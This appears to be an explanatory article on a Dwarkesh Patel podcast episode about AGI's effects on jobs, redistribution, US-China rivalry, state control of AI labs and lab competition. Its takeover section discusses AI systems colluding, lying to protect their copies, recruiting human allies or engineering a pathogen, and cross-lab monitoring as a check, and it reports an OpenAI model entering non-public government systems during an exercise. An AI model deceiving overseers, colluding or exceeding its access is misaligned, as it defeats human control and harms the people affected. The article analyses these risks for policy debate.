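The longest segment of the episode is about consumer demand, or who would buy what the machines make if workers lost their wages. Patel put this question to Imas in 2026, after Citrini predicted in a widely read scenario that automating white-collar work would cause a recession.

Imas thought AGI could plausibly cause a wave of unemployment but not a shrinking economy. Every dollar of output is income to somebody. If wages fall from $60 to $10 of every $100 of output, the owners of capital get the other $50. Output shrinks only if they neither spend nor invest it, and Patel thought it would be crazy for nobody to want more data centres in a world with AGI. This seems right for the long run. In the short run, though, investment can fall behind saving, as it does in ordinary recessions, and a sudden loss of wages could cause a recession.

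The economy can also grow without making what most people need. Owners might use their $50 to build more data centres while former workers struggle to buy groceries. Patel argued this gets worse over time because the people who never tire of accumulating capital save the most and end up with most of the wealth. Imas replied that rich families have historically spent or given away their fortunes. Patel and Trammell thought this could change if people live much longer or put their wealth into trusts that keep growing.

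### Sharing the income

Patel calls himself very libertarian by inclination, but he has said that capital replacing labour "justifies a huge amount of redistribution". Smith told Benzell and Fradkin that he was "pretty uncertain" about employment, but more confident that people would find ways to share the wealth if humans stay in control of AI. Patel and Smith may agree more about redistribution than about jobs.

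Fast growth would make it affordable. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) proposes giving a small part of the extra output to workers whose labour has lost value, though it warns that the politics would be difficult. After five years of 20% growth, a tax of 10% of output would raise about a quarter of today's GDP.

Trouble is more likely if AI is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces. A company that replaces a $100,000 employee with a $95,000 AI system saves only $5,000, which leaves little to compensate people who lose their jobs. Molly Kinder calls this kind of outcome the "messy middle". Patel and Trammell thought it would require an unlikely combination of circumstances. Imas worried more about it happening slowly, because governments respond to sudden unemployment but may ignore a gradual shift into worse jobs. Telephone operators lost their jobs to automation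 over about 20 years, and many ended up in lower-paid work.

The show notes mention a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds), but the episode discusses redistribution only briefly. The interview with Imas and Trammell covers it in much more detail. Imas worried that people who depend on a government cheque are at the mercy of whoever is in power. He saw an advantage in "universal basic capital", where everyone owns shares, because property rights would protect them. The difference is probably one of degree, since a government that can cancel a payment can also tax or seize shares. Shares also take time to pay off, and someone has to pick the right ones. A basic income could start at once, so there is a good case for using both.

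Trammell suggested separating how a government raises the money from how it distributes it. It could tax consumption, use the revenue to buy shares in AI companies at market prices, and distribute the shares. For countries with no AI industry, he suggested a sovereign wealth fund or subsidies that help citizens invest abroad. Patel worried that an ordinary index fund would miss private companies, but Trammell said that, excluding tiny companies, these make up well under 20% of the value of American companies. He would still spend something on retraining, in case AGI takes a long time to arrive.

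### What the 2026 jobs data show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread job displacement in payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

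The 19% is a relative figure. If employment among the less-exposed young workers had grown from 100 to 110, employment in the exposed group would be at about 89. The figure doesn't mean that AI has eliminated 19% of these jobs, and the gap can widen without layoffs if companies hire fewer people.

In an earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) put the gap at 16% after controlling for shocks to individual companies, so it is hard to explain entirely by exposed workers happening to be at struggling firms. They also found the losses concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than helping people do them. One would expect this pattern if AI is already replacing some beginners while complementing many of their senior colleagues.

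Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* explains that studies of AI's effect on jobs combine employment records with estimates of how exposed each occupation is. Exposed occupations could be doing badly for reasons other than AI. Imas, citing work by Yale's Budget Lab, told Patel that "you really have to squint" to see any effect across the whole economy. He also worried that companies might lay people off just to look up to date with AI, even if the layoffs left the companies worse off.

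This evidence doesn't settle what AGI would do, because today's AI leaves plenty for people to do in most jobs. Both Smith and Patel could expect high employment at this stage. If AI does nine tenths of a job, the worker can concentrate on the rest, and employment may rise if lower prices bring in enough new customers. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages hold up until shortly before they collapse, so good employment figures now are weak evidence about what happens once AI can do everything. A better warning sign would be falling pay for experienced workers in jobs that AI can do from start to finish, especially if compute is also getting cheaper.

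## What did they say about AI takeover, rivalry between states and control of the industry?

If AI does most of the work, people can no longer bargain with their labour. Patel told Bankless that people's influence would then rest on legal and economic control of a society in which AI systems also take part. He hoped those systems would obey human law for the same reason that most workers pay taxes to support retirees. Few workers feel a deep bond with a pensioner in Illinois, but they don't overthrow the government to avoid the tax. He said they might emigrate if the tax rate were 99%, and AI systems could likewise move to whichever country did least to protect people.

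In the a16z episode, Patel said his main worry was about AI systems "playing us off each other" (quoted in CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AI misalignment*), when people should be playing the AI systems off each other. He compared this to the East India Company, which played Indian provinces against one another until it controlled India. He also said that a few hundred conquistadors had taken over an empire of 10 million people, and that this had happened two or three times.

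### The East India Company and the conquistadors

These comparisons would apply to AI only if people were divided, the AI systems had knowledge their opponents lacked, and the systems' aims were similar enough for them to work together.

The Company's success in India depended mostly on divisions among Indians. At the Battle of Plassey in 1757, the Company's commander Robert Clive had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against perhaps 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal. Clive won largely because he had made a deal with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's generals, who wanted the throne and held his troops back. William Dalrymple's history *The Anarchy* (2019) stresses that Indian bankers helped finance the plot. The Company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765 and spent the money on more Indian soldiers. By 1803 it had an army of around 200,000.

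An AI system with money could hire people in much the same way, and each deal might look good to the person who made it. But the Company also had the British state and navy behind it, whereas AI systems run on chips in buildings where people can cut the power. Patel similarly told Bankless that people enter the age of AI controlling "all the stuff".

Patel emphasised the conquistadors' advantage in information. Cortés had learned from the conquest of Cuba, and Pizarro from Cortés, while the Incas didn't know that the Aztecs existed. Manco Inca, who led a later uprising, worked out that his men should avoid flat ground and throw rocks down on the horsemen, but by then it was too late. Copies of an AI model could have the same advantage if they pooled what they learned while governments kept their own failures secret.

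Historians give more weight to disease and local allies. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) calls it a myth that a handful of adventurers carried out the conquest alone. Cortés had fewer than 1,000 Spaniards at the siege of the Aztec capital in 1521, but tens of thousands of Indigenous allies fought beside them, many from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Smallpox had swept the city the year before and killed its new ruler. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the emperor before Pizarro arrived, and the emperor's sons fought a civil war over the succession.

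The conquistadors are a weaker precedent for an AI takeover because disease helped them, and an AI would have to bring about something similar itself, perhaps with an engineered pathogen. Their alliances with local peoples make Patel's worry more plausible, since the Tlaxcalans weren't naive about the Aztecs and still sided with the Spanish.

Patel thought competition between AI companies could reduce the danger of AI systems acting together. He told Bankless that Claude might lie to protect its own copies, so it would be safer to have an OpenAI model monitor a DeepSeek one, for example. He compared this to the checks and balances in the US Constitution. But fighting among the conquistadors didn't save the Aztec or Inca empires. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a force to arrest Cortés, who defeated it and recruited the survivors. Supporters of Pizarro's former partner killed Pizarro in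 1541. Rivalry between AI systems therefore probably helps people only if they can see it and act on it in time.

### A red telephone for AI

Patel also proposed to Bankless that the US and China set up something like the "red telephone" that linked Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis. If China caught one of its AI systems misbehaving, or attempting a coup and failing, it would tell the Americans, and the Americans would do the same for China. He likened this to the Aztecs telling the Incas how to fight horses.

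A channel like this would help most where the problem is ignorance, as it was in Peru. It would have done little in Bengal, where Mir Jafar knew whom he was dealing with and expected to gain. A government that thinks its AI gives it an edge could likewise ignore a warning. Neither government can report misbehaviour it hasn't noticed. The Cold War line also let each side explain what it was doing, whereas an AI alert may require a government to admit that it has lost control of its own system, which could reveal what the system can do and how poor the security is.

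During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel of this kind, in the form of government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The first talks took place during trade negotiations that September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). An earlier attempt, in Geneva in 2024, had stalled, according to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026). Their paper, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommends sending technical experts along with senior officials and sticking to shared risks such as cyberattacks and unreliable AI.

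At those negotiations, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out controls on chip exports. Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and to hold another round of talks in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, except that the White House calls AI "Super Intelligence".

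EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November the U.S. and Chinese governments hadn't announced a date for the next round of talks or said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should follow an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

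Bessent has spoken of "serious" incidents, and that threshold might exclude some of the early signs Patel wanted countries to share. For example, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

Daniel Kokotajlo of AI 2027 wants to go much further. On a Lawfare podcast, he discussed a plan for the US and China to be very open with each other about their AI research, so that neither feels it has to race. Unlike a hotline, this would address the rivalry itself, but it would require much more trust.

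### What the rivalry is about

Patel thinks compute will matter to a country's strength the way population does now. He told Bankless that once AGI exists, a country's strength will depend on how many copies of it the country can run. He compared China's 1.4 billion people with Taiwan's roughly 20 million, and thought the US could end up in Taiwan's position if China had equally good models and far more compute.

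He expected export controls to keep the US ahead in chips for five to ten years. If AGI took longer, China would have caught up in chips and would have much more energy, and data from its automated factories. So far the American lead has held. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

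*Haunted by Intelligence*, The Cutting Floor's review of the episode, calls the episode's analysis of geopolitics weak and objects to the word "race", because calling AI development a race may turn it into one. The second criticism is a problem for Patel, who wants the US to stay ahead of China but also wants the two countries to warn each other about their AI systems. These aims are compatible, since the US and the Soviet Union competed while keeping a hotline, but competition gives each side a reason to hide its failures. Sedensky reported in *Bessent* (2026) that Trump has already resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up.

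### Is AI more like the bomb or the industrial revolution?

In the episode, Patel said intelligence is "much more like the industrial revolution" than the nuclear bomb, according to CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AGI*. The industrial revolution was a broad process of growth and automation with no single machine at its centre, while a bomb is a self-contained technology with an obvious military use. If AI is a weapon, a government has a strong case for owning it. But a state can run a bomb programme as one secret project, whereas nationalizing AI in the same way could mean taking over part of almost every industry.

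Patel returned to this in March 2026, after the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The dispute was over a $200 million contract from July 2025 in which Anthropic ruled out using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". By February, according to the timeline in *AI Just Entered Its Manhattan Project Era*, the Pentagon was also considering using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry.

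The technology analyst Ben Thompson made the case against Anthropic in a passage quoted by Gruber (2026). He argued that international law ultimately depends on power and that nuclear weapons limit even the US, which can bomb Iran but not North Korea. He said that if AI becomes as powerful as nuclear weapons, a company that controls it will have a power base that could rival the US military, and no government would tolerate that. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, published on the site of the podcast's host firm, a16z, makes a version of this argument. It describes a fictional private bomb-maker called McBombalds that keeps its own arsenal, can disable the kill switch, and says its executives can be trusted.

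Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, replied that neither private companies nor the Pentagon are ideal stewards of superintelligence, and that nobody is qualified. He was concerned about state control partly because of the falling cost of surveillance. He estimated that having AI watch every CCTV camera in the US would cost about $30 billion a year, and that this could soon fall to $300 million.

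His industrial comparison is weak, though, because the industrial revolution involved thousands of workshops and factories, while only a few companies train the most capable models. A government could take over those companies and let everyone else build on their models, much as a state can own the power grid without owning the factories that use it. In an interview with Anthropic's Jack Clark, the journalist Derek Thompson suggested that the nuclear comparison applies only to the parts of AI that resemble nuclear weapons, and not to making office workers a bit more productive. This seems the most useful distinction, and it supports strict control of a few dangerous capabilities, which doesn't require the state to own the labs.

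American policy in late 2026 also stops short of ownership. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

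| | White House accord | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Legislation |
| Checks on labs | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs |
| Power to stop training | None in law | The government could block risky training |
| Who owns the models | Private companies | Private companies |

Amodei also wants labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. His proposal is somewhat like nuclear reactor licensing, where a company owns the plant but needs the state's permission to run it. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the few companies that could easily afford to comply, but the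 proposal would also let the government stop Anthropic's training.

Patel had a different objection to rules of this kind. In March he accepted that some regulation is needed, but he didn't know how to design it so that a government couldn't use it to take control. He was especially wary of vague terms such as "catastrophic risk". A power to block "risky" training would have this problem unless the law defined the risk narrowly. Still, the Pentagon pressured Anthropic without any such law, so leaving AI unregulated wouldn't protect the labs from the government. A voluntary accord is also weakest when a lab has the most to gain by breaking it.

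### Why are there so many labs, and does brand matter?

The last topic before the closing remarks is competition between AI companies. The speakers discussed why the number of companies at the frontier was rising even though training cost more, since higher fixed costs would normally be expected to leave fewer competitors. They also discussed whether brand or capability decides who wins.

The potential market was growing too, which is part of the answer. If the cost of training a frontier model rises fourfold while the income companies can expect from it rises twelvefold, the market can support three times as many companies. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). The company still made an operating loss, so fast-growing revenue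 doesn't guarantee that a lab can cover its costs.

Ideas also spread quickly. DeepSeek, for example, published the method behind its reasoning model R1. In his December 2025 essay, Patel suggested that staff moving between labs, rumours and reverse engineering had kept any one company from getting far ahead. Companies can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Reuters later reported that one American official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

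By December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the strongest public models, and the best Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) were some months behind. So no single lab had won, but only a few were at the top. Joining them may become harder. Anthropic has disclosed about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, and few newcomers could raise close to that much.

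Anthropic's growth suggests that capability matters more than brand, at least for business customers. ChatGPT is much better known to the public than Claude, but a company buying a coding agent can test several and switch if another works better. Brand probably matters more to people who use a chatbot casually and have little reason to compare.

Network effects, where a product improves as more people use it, could eventually matter more than either. They have been weak so far, but continual learning could make them strong, because the lab with the most customers would have the most on-the-job experience to learn from. That lab could then pull away from its rivals, leaving fewer of the independent models that Patel was counting on to monitor one another as a safeguard.
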